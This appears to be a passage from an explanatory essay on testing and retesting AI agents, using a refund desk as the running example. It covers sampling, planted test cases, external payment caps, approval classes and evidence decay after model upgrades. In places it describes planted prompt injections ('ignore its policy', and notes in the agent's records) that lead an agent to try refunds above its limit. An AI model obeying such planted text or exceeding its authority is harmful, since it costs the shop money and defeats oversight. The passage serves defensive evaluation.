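Waiting for rare cases to arrive is slow, so the shop can search for them. It might take 200 refused requests and 200 approved ones from its archive and run the agent on all 400. Suppose the agent overpays on 4 of the refused requests and wrongly refuses 8 of the approved ones. Its error rate on the sample is 3%, but refusals make up half the sample and only 5% of the live queue, so the shop has to reweight the groups, as Wang did with the home-care decisions. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design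 Domains* (2026) bases the weights on how common each group should be in live work. For the refund desk, that gives an error rate of 0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 4%, or 3.9%. The shop gets much better evidence about refusals this way than from a random sample of 400, which would contain only about 20 refusals.

Some situations are too rare even for the archive, so the team has to invent them. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for checking AI agents used in drug development, chooses test scenarios by risk because exhaustive testing is generally infeasible. The scenarios include representative cases, borderline conditions, foreseeable misuse and rare but serious failures. A refund desk might test the agent with a claim just over its payment limit, a customer who sends the same photograph with three orders, and a message with an instruction to ignore its policy.

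Planted cases can show that an agent is capable of a failure, but not how often the failure will happen. Kaur proves more generally that a clean result on test cases places no upper limit on failures in live work unless something links the two kinds of case. The shop could reweight the planted cases if it knew how often such requests arrive, but it often doesn't.

A well-chosen planted test can still provide more evidence than thousands of ordinary requests. Kaur advises trying the test on a system known to have the fault. Suppose a set of planted messages trips up a faulty agent 90% of the time and a sound agent 10% of the time. If a new agent passes, the odds that it has the fault fall to a ninth of their previous value. If a bad agent showed the fault on 1 ordinary request in 1,000 and an acceptable agent on 1 in 2,000, it would take about 4,400 ordinary requests without the fault to lower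 the odds as much. A test that trips up good and bad agents equally often provides no evidence, even if its messages look alarming.

The shop can also estimate the chance that the next request will bring a new kind of failure. The Good-Turing estimate divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of cases. If 500 requests reveal nine kinds of failure, four of which occurred only once, the chance is roughly 4/500, or 0.8%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on this chance that stays valid however often a team checks it. On records of real coding agents, this bound was tighter than the Good-Turing version corrected for repeated checking. It also works when the test cases come from a different mix than live work, if the team knows how the two mixes differ. The bound doesn't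 cover how serious a new kind of failure would be, which could range from a misspelt name to a payment to a criminal.

### Rules that should not be rates

No practical number of cases is enough to show that the worst failures are rare enough. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 requests without such a failure, or 300 days of work at 1,000 requests a day. It is better to make these failures impossible, or nearly so, than to measure how rare they are.

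Song's scheme requires a 100% pass rate over repeated trials for rules about safety, authority and when to hold back, compared with 95% for the quality of results. This sensibly stops a team from accepting breaches of authority in exchange for better letters. But a perfect score over 20 trials is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to 14%, so testing alone can't ensure that the agent follows these rules. Song and Srivastava both want software outside the model to enforce limits on the agent's authority. For example, the payment system could reject any refund above £50 from the agent's account, however often the agent requests one.

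In an invented example from Srivastava, testers plant notes in the records a refund agent reads, and in 3 of 20 scenarios the agent tries to pay more than its limit. The team then adds a separate authorisation check on the server. The planted notes still lead the agent to attempt the payments, so it hasn't become more reliable, but the check blocks all 60 forced attempts.

Sixty clean attempts would be weak evidence about a language model, because its behaviour varies from run to run. For a fixed rule in ordinary software, a developer can also read the code and test amounts just below, at and just above the limit. Srivastava warns that two safeguards may fail together. If one fails 10% of the time and the other 20%, they fail together 2% of the time if their failures are unrelated, but could do so up to 10% of the time if they are related. A payment cap and a fraud alarm that read the same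 faulty customer record might well fail together.

Absolute rules suit actions that nobody can undo. Srivastava sorts an agent's actions into four classes: those with no outside effect, those that software can reverse automatically, those that take effort or compensation to reverse, and those that are irreversible. The organisation chooses a class, and a person must approve any action in that class or above. At the refund desk, looking up an order is in the lowest class, and reporting a customer to the police is in the highest. If the shop holds a refund for 24 hours, it can cancel the refund before the money leaves, so it can set an acceptable error rate for a decision that would otherwise need approval.

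These rules have drawbacks. A £50 cap sends every valid £60 claim to a clerk, and without a daily limit it can't stop an agent from paying a thousand bad £40 claims. The rules also cover only the harms someone anticipated, so the shop still needs random checks and a bound like Li and colleagues'.

### When evidence expires

A shadow run tests one configuration (a particular model with its instructions, tools and data) on cases from one period. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) calls the later weakening of this evidence "evidence decay" and recommends that teams state in advance which changes invalidate a claim and how much to retest when they occur.

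Even a small model upgrade can hurt the performance of software written around the older version. *AgentSPEX* (2026) compares two coding agents on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified before and after a switch from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6. One fell from 76.8% to 75.6%, which could easily be chance, and the other from 78.0% to 71.2%, which probably isn't. *AgentSPEX* presents a rival system, so its developers had an interest in this result, but the comparison is a good reason not to judge a change by its version number.

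A supplier's benchmark scores can't replace shadow testing. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that two sound pieces of evidence don't automatically support a conclusion that needs both. For example, a shadow run of the old agent and a higher benchmark score for the new model are not a test of the new agent, even together. Reynolds cites legal research tools whose sellers claimed that the way the tools were built kept them free of invented answers. A later evaluation found invented answers on more than 17% of queries.

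Age alone isn't a good reason to discard results. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) advises asking which part of a conclusion depends on the current system. How often two clerks agree doesn't depend on the agent, so that figure still holds after a change of model, though not after a change in the returns policy. A change in the mix of requests may leave the agent's rate for each type unchanged. If refusals rise from 5% to 10% of the queue and the refund agent still matches 40% of them and 97% of approvals, its overall agreement falls from 94% to about 91%. The shop can calculate this without rerunning anything, unless new kinds of request have appeared.

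Srivastava proposes a register that records what each piece of evidence depends on, with these default responses to a change:

| Dependence on the changed part | Very small change | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Discard |
| Relevant | Keep | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | Keep | Keep | Review |

Evidence awaiting a retest can support the agent's existing permission until a deadline, but it can't justify giving the agent more autonomy. At the refund desk, the agreement rate depends critically on the model, so a major new model invalidates it. The test of the payment cap remains valid because the cap is in the payment system. Srivastava says nobody has validated the scheme and it doesn't yet account for many small changes adding up. Banks in the United States have no official template either. Srivastava says the model risk guidance that regulators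 issued in April 2026 excludes generative and agentic AI.

Published recommendations for the size of a retest are modest. GitLab's *Working with AI prompts* tells developers to test a new model before fully switching to it and to run automatic checks for regressions. GitLab's *UX maturity guidelines for AI-assisted features* recommends testing with at least 100 prompts that represent expected use. Bhardwaj calculates that 100 trials per scenario can detect a drop of 10 percentage points 90% of the time. Detecting a 5-point drop takes about four times as many. Bhardwaj also estimates that 50 scenarios with 100 trials each would cost $25,000 to $75,000 at $5 to $15 per run, though the study's own 7,605 trials cost $227.

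The shop can learn more from a small retest by running the old and new versions on the same files. Suppose that on 300 files the new version loses 14 matches the old one had and gains 4. If the two versions were equally good, a split this uneven would come up about 3% of the time, so the shop has good reason to spend an afternoon reading the 14 lost matches before switching.

It would be reasonable for the refund desk to rerun the 300 files and all the planted cases after any change to the model, instructions or tools. A new model would also need a fresh shadow run for any work the agent does alone, with enough refusals to retest the overpayment limit, and clerks would approve its refunds until it passed. If a tool changed, the shop could limit the extra testing to requests that use it. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) suggests light monitoring between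 fuller tests, which matters because a supplier may change a model without announcing it. Running the same 50 files every night would reveal a large drop in performance by morning, but a drop of two or three points could go unnoticed for weeks.
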